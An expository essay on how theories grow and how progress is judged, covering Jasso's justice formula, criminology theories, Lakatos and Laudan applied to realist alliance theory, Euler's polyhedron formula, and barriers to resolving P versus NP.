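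Jasso kept something from each theory. The comparison with a just reward, which tells underpayment from overpayment, corresponds to status value theory's comparison with an expected reward. The ratio is the kind of comparison that equity theory makes. Equity theory's condition also survives in a changed role. Suppose the just reward is proportional to investment at a rate k that is the same for everyone, so that

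justice evaluation = ln(reward / (k × investment))

Two people then have the same evaluation exactly when their ratios of reward to investment are equal. Anna and Ben both have an evaluation of −0.69. Equal ratios therefore show that two people are treated equally well or badly, but not that either is treated fairly.

The formula also has consequences that the earlier theories lacked. It gives degrees of injustice, which can be averaged over a group. Anna and Clara together earn £80, the total they should earn, but their average evaluation is (−0.69 + 0.41)/2 = −0.14. Inequality around the just reward therefore lowers the average even when the total is right. Jasso developed the theory for whole groups and societies in 1980.

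Jasso's formula leaves out some of what the two older theories covered. It takes the £40 as given, whereas status value theory was meant to explain where people's expectations come from. Equity theory also predicted how people react to injustice, for example that an underpaid worker will put in less effort or quit, and the formula makes no such predictions. Wagner and Berger thought it unlikely that an integrated theory would keep all its predecessors' predictions. Giving up the two older theories for Jasso's formula would have meant a small Kuhn-loss, but researchers didn't need to give them up, since the formula can be combined with a separate theory of expectations or reactions.

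### What logic can settle and what needs data

Jasso's formula is more precise than status value theory, and anyone can see this without collecting data. But precision is easy to come by. Two other formulas also give zero for a just reward and call Anna underpaid and Clara overpaid:

| Formula | Anna (20, just reward 40) | Clara (60, just reward 40) |
|---|---|---|
| ln(actual / just) | −0.69 | +0.41 |
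| (actual − just) / just | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| actual − just | −20 | +20 |

All three are equally exact, and logic alone does not show which describes people's sense of injustice. Jasso's evidence for the logarithm came from a survey in which Baltimore residents judged how fairly fictitious people were paid.

Mathematics can narrow the choice, though. Jasso showed in 1990 that the logarithm of the ratio is, up to a constant factor, the only formula of this kind that meets two conditions. First, the result must not depend on the currency. The simple difference fails this condition, since counting in pence turns −20 into −2,000. Second, the effect of an extra pound must not depend on the just reward. The middle formula fails this condition, because an extra pound adds 1/40 when the just reward is £40 and only 1/80 when it is £80. The proof reduces the choice between formulas to whether people's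 judgements meet these two conditions, which is still an empirical question.

The gains from elaboration can be sorted in a similar way. Logic alone can establish a gain in rigour. If someone shows that a conclusion follows from fewer assumptions, or that it never followed at all, no experiment can undo the result. Logic can also establish that a later theory claims more than an earlier one, in scope or precision, but not that the additional claims are true. A gain in fit, by definition, can only be established with data.

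Researchers can check on paper whether an integrated theory recovers the old predictions, but its new predictions need testing. Judging proliferation requires observations of the new phenomena. Judging competition or variation also requires observations, unless one theory contradicts itself or the rivals make the same predictions.

Scope and precision are unreliable signs of progress in a field with few observations. A theory that claims more can be wrong in more ways, which is useful when someone is going to test it. Without tests, a theorist gets credit for bold claims without any risk of being shown wrong. Ten successive elaborations, each broader and more precise than the last, could move further and further from the truth and still all count as elaborations under Wagner and Berger's definitions.

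### How far the original cases reach

Wagner and Berger chose programmes they knew intimately, including Berger's own. This was a reasonable way to work out a scheme, since it takes years to learn how the theories in a programme are related. Their cases show that sociological theory can grow, but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Berger and Zelditch's *Theoretical Research Programs* (1993) added more histories, all concerning group processes, which a reviewer in *Contemporary Sociology* called "successful case studies". Without failures for comparison, a set of successes can't show which relations between theories distinguish programmes that grow from programmes that stall.

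The programmes behind the scheme also used laboratory experiments, so researchers could test a new variant of a theory fairly soon after it appeared. An experimenter can bring together two strangers who differ only in what they have heard about each other, and can repeat this a month later to test a new prediction. Researchers who can't run such experiments can still use the five relations to describe their theories, but they are extrapolating if they treat elaboration or integration as a sign of progress.

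### The scheme applied to criminology

Criminology is a useful test case because it has plenty of data but few controlled experiments on the causes of crime. In a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, Heidt asked whether new theories of crime were merely old ones recycled. The thesis covers sociological theories published since 1945. Heidt read the main texts and traced what each theorist had taken from earlier theorists and what had changed.

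Heidt concluded that theory had accumulated and that elaboration was the most common relation. For example, Edwin Sutherland held that people learn crime from those around them but did not explain how. In 1966 Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers explained this learning with B. F. Skinner's principle of operant conditioning, which holds that people repeat behaviour that is rewarded and drop behaviour that is punished. Akers later developed this into social learning theory.

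The new theory's relations to its predecessors are less clear than its history. It is an elaboration of Sutherland's theory because it specifies a mechanism, and a proliferation of Skinner's because it applies an idea about learning in general to crime. Others have called it an integration, but Heidt considers that debatable, partly because critics doubt that the result is faithful to Sutherland. One theory can stand in different relations to two predecessors without contradiction, but the number of integrations someone counts in criminology will depend on how they classify cases like this.

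Control theory, which attributes crime to weak restraints, shows how a series of theories can stall even when there is no lack of observations. Albert Reiss, Walter Reckless and Ivan Nye each published a version in the 1950s. Reckless distinguished inner restraints, such as a strong self-concept, from outer ones, such as family and friends, and added various "pushes" and "pulls" towards crime without defining them clearly. Nye had data but never separated the theory from them. Heidt found that these theories were too vague to test against one another, and that they neither covered more phenomena nor became more specific over the decade.

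In 1969 Travis Hirschi drew on earlier versions of control theory to state one with explicit assumptions and hypotheses, and he used data to show how to test it. In his theory, people form a bond to society through attachment, commitment, involvement and belief, and the weaker the bond, the more likely they are to offend. This theory could compete with David Matza's theory of drift, in which people first have to excuse an offence to themselves, for instance by saying that the victim deserved it. Hirschi thought a weak bond was enough without an excuse, so a researcher could look for offenders who have weak bonds but make no excuses. In Heidt's account, Hirschi's clarity turned a linear programme into a competing one.

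Criminologists in the 1980s had clear theories and plentiful data, but their tests did not produce a winner. They compared Hirschi's control theory with Akers's learning theory and with strain theory, which attributes crime to the gap between people's goals and their legitimate means of reaching them. Learning theory usually had the strongest support, but few criminologists concluded that it should replace the others. Part of the difficulty was that Hirschi's theory does better in questionnaires where people report their own offences than with other kinds of data, so the choice of data could favour one side. If competition can end like this even when survey data are plentiful, researchers with few observations should not expect it to eliminate many theories.

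Integration was disputed too. Hirschi objected that combining theories usually destroys a basic assumption of at least one of them. In control theory, the motive for crime is constant and crime depends on what restrains people, whereas in learning theory the motive varies, so a combined theory has to drop one of these assumptions. Hirschi's objection doesn't rule out integration, but it suggests that anyone who combines theories should be able to say which assumptions they dropped and which predictions were lost as a result.

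Heidt's finding of accumulation is weaker evidence for progress than it sounds. Heidt used a dictionary definition of accumulation as gathering together or increasing in quantity. By that definition, showing that later theorists borrowed from earlier ones is nearly enough to show accumulation. But theorists who borrow may only be repeating old ideas. Hirschi said that control theorists had "closed the circle" and begun to repeat themselves, since they drew so heavily on the classical criminology of the eighteenth century. When Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson returned to classical ideas in 1990, in a theory of self-control, Heidt counted the borrowing as proliferation. The history fits both repetition and proliferation, and choosing between them requires knowing whether the new theory explains anything that the classical one could not.

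The thesis was not fully independent either. Wagner advised Heidt by email, and Heidt credits these emails for the classification of some of the newest theories. The thesis also leaves out Marxist criminology and all contributions from psychology and biology.

### Telling an elaboration from a renaming

Researchers who study how people look for information have the same worry about recycled theories, and their work offers a better way to check for them. Agarwal notes that different researchers explain why someone needs information in terms of a "gap", "uncertainty" or an "anomalous state of knowledge". If these terms mean the same thing, replacing one with another adds nothing. Diane Sonnenwald distinguishes noticing a lack of knowledge from needing information, because people can notice a gap and not care about it. This distinction could be an elaboration, since it would imply, for instance,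 that some people who know they are ignorant of a subject never look anything up, whereas a theory that equates the gap with the need would predict that they do.

To tell whether a new theory differs from an old one or only renames it, an analyst can write out both, match their terms as well as possible, and look for a consequence that only one of them has. If there is none, the new theory is a renaming. Any difference in wording that remains after the matching but affects no prediction is at most a gain in clarity. Wagner and Berger's definitions suggest this test, since they involve comparing structures and predictions, but they leave the matching to the analyst.

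Information scientists have tried to make the matching more systematic. *Theory growth in information science* introduces tools for reconstructing and formalising a theory, and applies them to a theory of information seeking. Agarwal reports that in 1998 Pertti Vakkari then applied Wagner and Berger's scheme, together with formal methods for comparing the structures of theories, to a series of studies of information seeking. Vakkari concluded that the theories had grown by elaboration. He also argued that researchers need not have set out to build a programme together, as long as their studies overlap in concepts and facts. This makes the scheme usable in fields where people work alone or in rival schools.

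Agarwal's paper maps the elements of many models of information seeking onto one another and builds a unified model from selected elements. This mapping is useful for exposing duplicate terms, but less useful for showing that the unified model is an integration in Wagner and Berger's sense, because a model can contain all the elements of earlier models without predicting anything they did not. Agarwal does, however, derive propositions from the unified model for later studies to test.

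One weakness of reconstruction is that a vague theory can usually be written out in several ways. Someone formalising Reckless's theory would have to decide what a "push" is, and one definition might make Hirschi's theory look like a refinement while another made it look like a rival. The person reconstructing the theory may also add precision that the original lacked, which would make the next theory in the series look like a smaller step than it was. It is therefore worth having supporters of both theories check the reconstruction before anyone uses it to decide whether the later theory is new.

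## Case histories judged by predictions and solved problems

A good reconstruction can show that a new theory differs from an old one, but not that the new one is better. Students of war and diplomacy can't rerun 1914 with different alliances to find out which theory is better, but they can look back over a series of theories and ask what each revision achieved. Many of them take their method from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose ideas Wagner and Berger adapted for sociology.

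The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's method as a radical revision of Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Popper counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Lakatos thought that defenders can save any theory from any observation by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term. He therefore asked which rescues are acceptable, which required him to examine a series of theories rather than a single one.

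### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core and a protective belt. The hard core is the set of claims that members of the programme have decided not to give up, which in Newtonian astronomy were the laws of motion and gravity. The protective belt is the set of auxiliary assumptions that members revise instead, such as the number of planets and their masses. Members also share a rough plan for developing the belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet circling a fixed sun, then let the sun move too, and then added the pull of the other planets. He knew that the early models were wrong and what to work on next.

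A revision to a theory is theoretically progressive if it predicts something new, and empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. Lakatos required both, and called a programme degenerating if its revisions fell short. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, because astronomers could calculate where to point a telescope and found the planet within a degree of the predicted position. The Vulcan hypothesis about Mercury's orbit also led to a new prediction, but astronomers never found the planet.

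Revisions that fall short are ad hoc, and Lakatos distinguished three kinds. The first kind predicts nothing beyond the facts it was meant to explain. An astronomer would be making this kind of revision by saying that Vulcan exists but no instrument can detect it. The second kind makes new predictions, but none succeed, as happened with the actual Vulcan hypothesis. The third kind has nothing to do with the programme's plan, even if its predictions succeed. For example, someone could fit a curve to Mercury's past positions and predict next year's position quite well, but nothing in Newton's approach suggests that curve, and it would not help predict the positions of Venus.

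### When a prediction counts as new

Lakatos at first required a theory to predict facts that nobody had expected. This standard wrongly excludes Einstein's 1915 explanation of Mercury's orbit, which physicists regarded as strong evidence for general relativity. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, by what they later put at about 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein derived that figure from general relativity.

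In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact can count as new, whatever its age, if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Lakatos accepted the change. John Worrall later turned it into the rule that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it (quoted in Moravcsik 2003, *Liberal International Relations Theory*).

The rule depends on what counts as using a fact. Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds. If wanting to explain a fact counts as using it, Mercury's orbit does not support general relativity. On Worrall's narrower reading, a theorist uses a fact only if he needs it to fix something the theory left open. Mercury's orbit then does support general relativity, because the theory contained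 no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get 43 arcseconds. This reading is also easier to apply, since it requires studying the theory rather than the theorist's letters.

Both definitions are hard to apply in the social sciences. In *Progress in International Relations Theory*, Moravcsik reports that his editors, Elman and Elman (2003), thought that requiring a fact to be unknown would rule out almost any social behaviour, since someone has usually seen it before. They preferred Zahar's kind of definition, but worried that it depends on private knowledge about the researcher. Under a third definition, a fact is new if existing rival theories did not predict it. The Elmans considered this too lenient, because theorists can always add an assumption to cover a known fact. Moravcsik thinks adding one is harder than they suggest, since it often contradicts the programme's hard core.

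Moravcsik also argues that some theories of international politics meet even the strictest definition. In 1795 Immanuel Kant argued that republics would be more peaceful, when only a handful existed. Political scientists later found that democracies rarely, if ever, fight one another. Kant could not have fitted his theory to wars that had not happened yet, which counts in its favour. But he distinguished republics from democracies, and later researchers already knew the historical record when they chose their own definitions of democracy and war. So only the general idea was new in Lakatos's original sense, not the precise claim that researchers tested.

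### Vasquez on realism and the balancing of power

The best-known dispute over Lakatos in international relations concerns realism, a family of theories in which states struggle for power and security. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states have to look after themselves because no authority stands above them. He concluded that they tend to balance against the strongest state, by arming or forming alliances, rather than bandwagon, or join it. Waltz wrote that balancing would prevail wherever there is no world government and states want to survive.

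Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, examined what realists did when the evidence on balancing turned out badly. His article in the *American Political Science Review* covers historical and case-study research rather than statistical work. Lakatos had given no practical indicators of degeneration, so Vasquez drew up four:

1. A revision mainly introduces concepts or reformulations that explain away contrary evidence.
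2. It points to no new facts beyond that evidence.
3. It has no new propositions that have passed a test.
4. After several revisions, the theories in the family contradict each other, so that one of them is likely to be right whatever happens.

Vasquez's first case was Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Walt studied alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found that states balanced against threats rather than power. He found the same pattern in the Cold War. If states had balanced against power, fewer of them would have joined the United States, whose coalition was much stronger than the Soviet one. Walt presented this "balance of threat" theory as a refinement of the older theory. Vasquez considered it a refutation whose name made it sound like a refinement. In Waltz's theory, a powerful state is a threat because nobody can be sure how it will use its power, so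 states that balance against threats should also balance against power.

In 1994 Randall Schweller went further and argued that bandwagoning is more common than balancing, because many states side with the strong in the hope of gain. Walt had used "bandwagoning" to mean siding with the source of danger, whereas Schweller included any opportunistic siding with the stronger party, so they disagreed about its frequency partly because they were counting different things. Vasquez was more troubled that Schweller presented his result as a truer form of realism, which meant that behaviour Waltz had called untypical now also counted as support for realist theories.

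In 1990 Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder addressed the failure of states to balance. They argued that when there are several great powers, states make one of two mistakes. They may tie themselves to reckless allies, as before 1914, or leave others to stop an aggressor, as in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder said the mistake depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. Vasquez objected that both of Waltz's conditions held in the 1930s, so the failure to balance should have counted against Waltz. He also doubted that their argument fit the history, because Britain hesitated more about going to war in 1914 than in 1939.

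The most damaging evidence came from Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, who examined the major conflicts between 1648 and 1945. He found that states threatened by a stronger power often hid from it or joined it (bandwagoning). Even Napoleon did not provoke the expected balancing. Many states accommodated him, and those that fought did so because France kept attacking them. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in 1995 that hiding and bandwagoning were compatible with neorealism, the form of realism that starts from the absence of world government. They also argued that Waltz's theory predicted some failures to balance, but conceded that it would be a problem for the theory if balancing were rare.

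Vasquez argued that by then some version of realism could claim support whether states balanced against power, balanced against threats, bandwagoned, hid, or left the balancing to others. Almost the only behaviour that would count against every version was a state putting other states' interests before its own. He compared this to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose" and concluded that the research on balancing was degenerating.

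He did not think anyone could prove degeneration logically, and he compared the verdict to a decision about where to place one's "research bets". His evidence covered one of realism's research programmes, so a cautious reader could conclude only that states do not balance as regularly as Waltz claimed, and keep using the rest of realism.

The choice of definition of a new fact matters for the second indicator. Walt's theory could explain why so many states joined the stronger side in the Cold War, but that fact was decades old, so it fails the strictest standard. On Zahar's definition, it would be new if Walt worked out the theory from the Middle East alone and then found that it also fitted the Cold War, but not if the puzzle of America's many allies gave him the idea. The order of chapters in a book doesn't show how the author arrived at the theory, so the Elmans' worry about private knowledge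 applies here.

### The realists' replies

The journal printed five replies in the same issue. In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) objected that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model. He also accused Vasquez of overlooking relevant research and of mistaking disagreement among realists for degeneration.

The point about disagreement is a good one, because Walt's theory and Schweller's can each be wrong, and evidence for one may count against the other. Physicists who defended particle and wave theories of light also contradicted each other, and that was not a sign of decay. Vasquez's fourth indicator is therefore a valid criticism only of people who claim every outcome as support for the family of theories. It does not show that the individual theories are untestable, and Vasquez accepted that evidence could refute each of them.

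Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, replied that history clearly shows both balancing and bandwagoning, and that the question is when states do each. He said the newer work added features of individual states to turn Waltz's theory of the international system into a theory of foreign policy. As with the integrated theory of bargaining, this is a gain only if researchers can check the conditions beforehand. For example, if a state bandwagons because it is dissatisfied with the existing order, they must be able to identify the dissatisfaction before the state picks a side.

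Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, accepted Lakatos's standards and claimed to meet them. They argued that their theory explained more than Waltz's, did so economically, and did not contradict the original's core. They also said that researchers had successfully applied their theory to new domains. If so, this is their best argument, because cases outside the two world wars could not have shaped a theory built to explain those wars. It would directly answer Vasquez's third indicator. His objection that a theory about leaders' beliefs is no longer realist would remain, but it concerns the theory's label.

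Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, rejected Vasquez's use of evidence. He argued that explanation rather than prediction is the ultimate criterion of a good theory, and that test results are always problematic because facts and theories depend on each other. He developed this point in his foreword to the Elmans' 2003 book with the example that people in the Middle Ages took it as a fact that the sun moves around the earth, and later theories changed that fact.

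This example supports Waltz less than it seems to. Copernicus's successors won with new evidence as well as a new interpretation of the sunrise. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system could not produce. A theory that overturns accepted facts needs similar successes elsewhere. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss Schroeder's findings, or any others, by saying that facts depend on theories.

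Waltz also complained that Vasquez had put realists with different assumptions into a single paradigm. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, similarly objected that Vasquez had confused the neorealist programme with the proposition that states commonly balance. They welcomed his attempt to apply Lakatos's criteria but thought he had misstated them.

Much of the dispute is about whether balancing belongs to realism's hard core or to its protective belt. If it belongs to the hard core, the newer theories abandoned the programme while keeping its name. If it belongs to the protective belt, Lakatos would expect it to be revised, and the only question is whether the revisions predicted anything new. Either way, Waltz's original claim about balancing held up poorly. The Elmans admitted in 1995 that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for it, and Schweller begins his own theory by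 denying that balancing is the normal response. We can learn a good deal about this one claim from the case history, but much less about realism as a whole.

### What the Elmans' volume made of Lakatos

The Elmans' 2003 volume collected appraisals of several research programmes without settling on Lakatos's criteria as the standard. Harvard's Belfer Center says in its summary of the book that the analyses show both strengths and limits of his criteria and a need for measures of scientific progress. In his foreword, Waltz defends teaching Lakatos because he demolishes simple ideas about testing, but admits that Lakatos's essay offers no clear guide to evaluating theories.

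In his chapter, Moravcsik warns against applying Lakatos in a doctrinaire way, and he believes most of the other contributors would broadly agree. Lakatos imagined a few theories competing to explain a whole domain until one absorbed the rest. Moravcsik doubts that this suits international relations, where different theories may work for different problems or explain different parts of the same event. An analyst of a trade negotiation might use liberal theory to explain what each government wants, realism to explain its power to coerce the others, and institutionalism to explain what it knows about them, without expecting any one theory to replace the other two.

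The volume also shows how easily appraisers can disagree. Schweller classified the newer realist theories as a progressive shift, while Moravcsik classified them as degenerating because he thought they borrowed liberal assumptions that no plausible realist core could accommodate. Both had an interest in the work they were judging. Moravcsik found that liberal theory, which he favoured, was progressive by every criterion he applied, and he acknowledged that this was awkward. Like Wagner and Berger, appraisers who know a programme well enough to reconstruct it often built it themselves.

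An article in *International Studies Quarterly*, whose abstract appeared on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that neither realism nor its main rivals deserve to be called research programmes, which casts doubt on whether Lakatos's criteria apply to them.

### Laudan's count of solved problems

Moravcsik suggested replacing Lakatos with the more pragmatic approach of Larry Laudan. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed to judge a theory by the problems it solves and the problems it creates:

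effectiveness = solved empirical problems − anomalies − conceptual problems

Each problem counts according to its importance. A field progresses when later theories score higher than earlier ones.

A solved problem counts whether the fact it explains is old or new, which largely removes the dispute about novelty. Anomalies are mainly problems that a rival theory has solved and this one has not. A problem that no theory has solved does not yet count against any of them. A theory's score can therefore fall when a rival explains something it does not, even if neither the theory nor the data has changed. Conceptual problems include vagueness as well as contradictions.

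The score can also rise without new data. Suppose, with invented weights, that a theory has solved problems worth 7 but has an anomaly worth 2 and a contradiction worth 3, so its score is 7 − 2 − 3 = 2. If a theorist removes the contradiction without losing any of the solutions, the score rises to 5. If someone then shows that the theory already explains the anomaly, the score rises to 9, because the 2 is now added instead of subtracted.

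In 1749, Alexis Clairaut resolved a conflict between Newton's theory and the moon's observed motion without needing new observations of the moon. The point where the moon is furthest from the earth takes about nine years to move around the orbit, but calculations from Newton's theory had given about eighteen. Clairaut, one of several mathematicians who got this result, had proposed adding a term to the law of gravity. He then carried the calculation further, found that the unmodified law gave roughly the right period, and withdrew his proposal.

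One of Laudan's own examples is a conceptual problem in the work of Michael Faraday, who wanted to explain electricity without forces acting across empty space. The chemist Robert Hare showed by reasoning that Faraday's early model still needed such forces, though only over very short distances. Hare's criticism did not raise the theory's score, but Faraday could not have corrected the model without knowing about the fault.

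Clairaut's result is easy to score because Newton's theory gained a solution and lost nothing. Most comparisons are harder, including that of Waltz and Walt. The weights below are again invented, and w is the seriousness of Vasquez's objection that power and threat should not be separated.

| Problem | Waltz (1979) | Walt (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Why states ally against a powerful and menacing neighbour | +3 | +3 |
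| Why so many states joined the stronger side in the Cold War | −2 | +2 |
| Conflict with the premise that power is itself the threat | 0 | −w |
| Total | 1 | 5 − w |

Walt's theory is an improvement if w is less than 4 and a step backwards if w is more than 4. The historical record does not determine w. A realist who cares about the unity of the school will set it high, while someone who only wants to explain alliances will set it close to zero.

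Counting problems is no easier. The second row treats the Cold War alliances as one problem, but one could also ask separately why Norway, Turkey and Japan each sided with the United States. Walt's advantage then grows with every country added, although his explanation hasn't changed. Laudan suggested reasons for giving a problem more weight, such as its being typical of the field, but he had no unit for measuring that weight. His formula is most useful when one theory solves everything another does and more, without creating new difficulties. When each theory solves something the other can't, the formula shows what the disagreement is about but can't resolve it.

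Laudan also separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. He held that researchers should accept the tradition with the best record so far, but that it can be reasonable to work on a young tradition with a poor overall record if it has been solving problems quickly. This distinction helps with new programmes, which are at a disadvantage in any count of past successes. Lakatos's method puts old programmes that might recover at a similar disadvantage.

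### Late verdicts and movable cores

In 1970 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit. A programme that looks degenerate today may be about to recover, and if waiting one year is reasonable, it is hard to say why waiting another would not be.

An example in Lakatos's *Methodology of scientific research programmes* shows that evidence supporting an idea can take about a century to arrive. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, which Prout's followers blamed on impure samples. But the figure stayed close to 35.5 as chemists purified their chlorine, and in the 1860s the chemist Jean Stas dismissed the idea as an illusion after very careful measurements. Around 1920 Francis Aston showed that chlorine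 is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. About three quarters are of the lighter kind, so the average is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Prout's followers had been right that the samples were impure, but no chemist of Stas's time could have detected this kind of impurity.

Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. He thought journals could refuse to publish such work and foundations could refuse to fund it. Feyerabend answered, in effect, that a method which lets researchers do whatever they like gives them no guidance. His objection seems right about advice to individuals. But a foundation with money for one programme has to choose now, and a programme's poor record is still some reason to choose another. The strength of that reason depends on how often degenerating programmes recover.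 We can't estimate this from Prout's case, because historians remember it for its recovery and haven't written about most of the ideas that never recovered.

Even the recovery of Prout's programme depends on how one describes its hard core. Prout was broadly right if the core was that atoms are built from a small number of common units, but wrong if it was that atomic weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's, because an atom of the lighter chlorine isotope weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom. A historian who knows the outcome can choose whichever description gives the verdict they prefer.

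Realists have the same freedom. Moravcsik describes a minimal version of their core, in which states are rational, self-interested, concerned about security, and without a government above them. It excludes only pure altruism and handing power to a world state, and most liberals accept it too. Realism can hardly degenerate with a core this broad, but it no longer differs from its rivals, and narrowing the core leaves it with many anomalies. The Elmans proposed a core of seven assumptions for neorealism but, according to Moravcsik, then acknowledged that Walt, Schweller and several other prominent realists did not accept all seven.

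A reconstruction is more informative if its author defines the programme's core before looking at how the programme fared, and shows whether the verdict changes under another reasonable definition. Vasquez similarly recommended that scholars specify where realist and non-realist explanations differ before they assess the evidence. Even then, a case history can establish only whether a series of revisions had produced successful new predictions by a certain date.

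In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon suggests studying balancing in its own right instead of treating it as a topic that belongs to realists. Researchers could then find out how often states balance, and under what conditions, without first agreeing on what realism is.

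## Proofs and impossibility results

Political scientists can argue for decades about whether realism degenerated, but nobody disputes Euclid's proof, from around 300 BC, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Its prime factors are therefore not on the list, so no finite list contains every prime. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the number is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A reader can check the proof in a minute without observing anything or knowing who Euclid was.

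Proofs also let people build on earlier work without redoing it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are given by a kind of cubic equation. Andrew Wiles then had to prove only the part of the conjecture that Ribet's argument needed, and could cite Ribet for the rest. After Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap. Mathematicians could see which step had failed, and Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way around it in 1994. Realists and their critics couldn't identify what had failed in the same way, because they couldn't agree on which claims belonged to the theory.

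Mathematicians take a lot on trust. Few of those who cite Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem have checked it, but anyone with the training can do so.

### How counterexamples improve definitions

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos used the history of this formula in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue between a teacher and students, with footnotes on what mathematicians actually did.

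The teacher presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1813:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. Only F has changed, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face. The total again stays the same.
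4. One triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The students then produce counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One response is to declare that these objects are not polyhedra, which Lakatos called monster-barring. This saves the formula, but we learn nothing from it. A more cautious response is to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents. That is safe, but it excludes other solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

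Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. A picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat, so the first step fails. Another counterexample is a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The second step fails here because the top face is now a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two. If mathematicians write both steps into the theorem as conditions, the theorem covers the L-shaped block and excludes the monsters for a stated reason.

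Later mathematicians extended the theory to cover the exceptions. For a solid with g tunnels through it, a single connected surface and no ring-shaped faces, V − E + F = 2 − 2g. The picture frame has one tunnel and its total is 0, which agrees with the formula. They improved the theorem and also made the vocabulary more precise, since "polyhedron" had been too vague to separate these cases.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) draw a harsher lesson from the same history. They point out that Euler's formula had been proved and checked but was still incorrect, because the concepts needed to exclude the counterexamples did not exist in 1750. A proof can be valid for the definition its author had in mind but not for the definition as written.

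### Barriers to settling P versus NP

Theoretical computer scientists have accumulated results about whether P equals NP, a question that half a century of work has not answered. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a huge Sudoku grid can be completed is in NP, because a completed grid is easy to check. In 1971 Stephen Cook asked, in effect, whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but several promising methods for proving it failed, and researchers eventually proved why they had failed.

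The first such result, or barrier, concerns diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor and Alan Turing. The theorist runs through all fast programs and constructs a problem on which each makes a mistake. Such an argument usually relativises, meaning that it still works if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it does not.

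The second oracle tells a program whether any given string of bits belongs to a secret set. The problem is to decide whether the set contains a string of length n. Someone who is given such a string can confirm it with one question, so the problem is in NP. A program without that help may have to try all 2ⁿ strings, and the set is chosen so that every fast program gives a wrong answer for some n. P and NP therefore differ with this oracle, so no relativising proof can show that P = NP. They are equal with the other oracle, so no relativising proof can show that P ≠ NP either.

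In the 1980s researchers turned to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They proved that some restricted kinds of circuits must be enormous to perform certain tasks, and hoped to lift the restrictions one by one. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that these proofs shared a pattern, which they called natural. Each proof identifies a property that no function computed by small circuits of the relevant kind has. Many functions do have the property, and it is easy to test for, given a function's complete table of outputs.

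Finding such a property for unrestricted circuits would also break a good deal of cryptography. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but which are supposed to look random to any efficient test. The property would provide an efficient test that distinguishes them from random functions. So if strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that problems in NP need large circuits. This barrier does not apply to proofs that P = NP.

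By then theorists had a method, arithmetisation, that avoided the first barrier. It replaces a logical formula with a polynomial, which can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 1990 it led to a theorem about interactive proofs that does not relativise, and theorists later combined it with diagonalisation to prove some circuit results that avoided both barriers. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle argument by letting programs also consult a polynomial version of the oracle. The known results from arithmetisation still held after this change, but methods whose results still hold after it cannot settle P versus NP either way. Aaronson and Wigderson called this barrier algebrisation.

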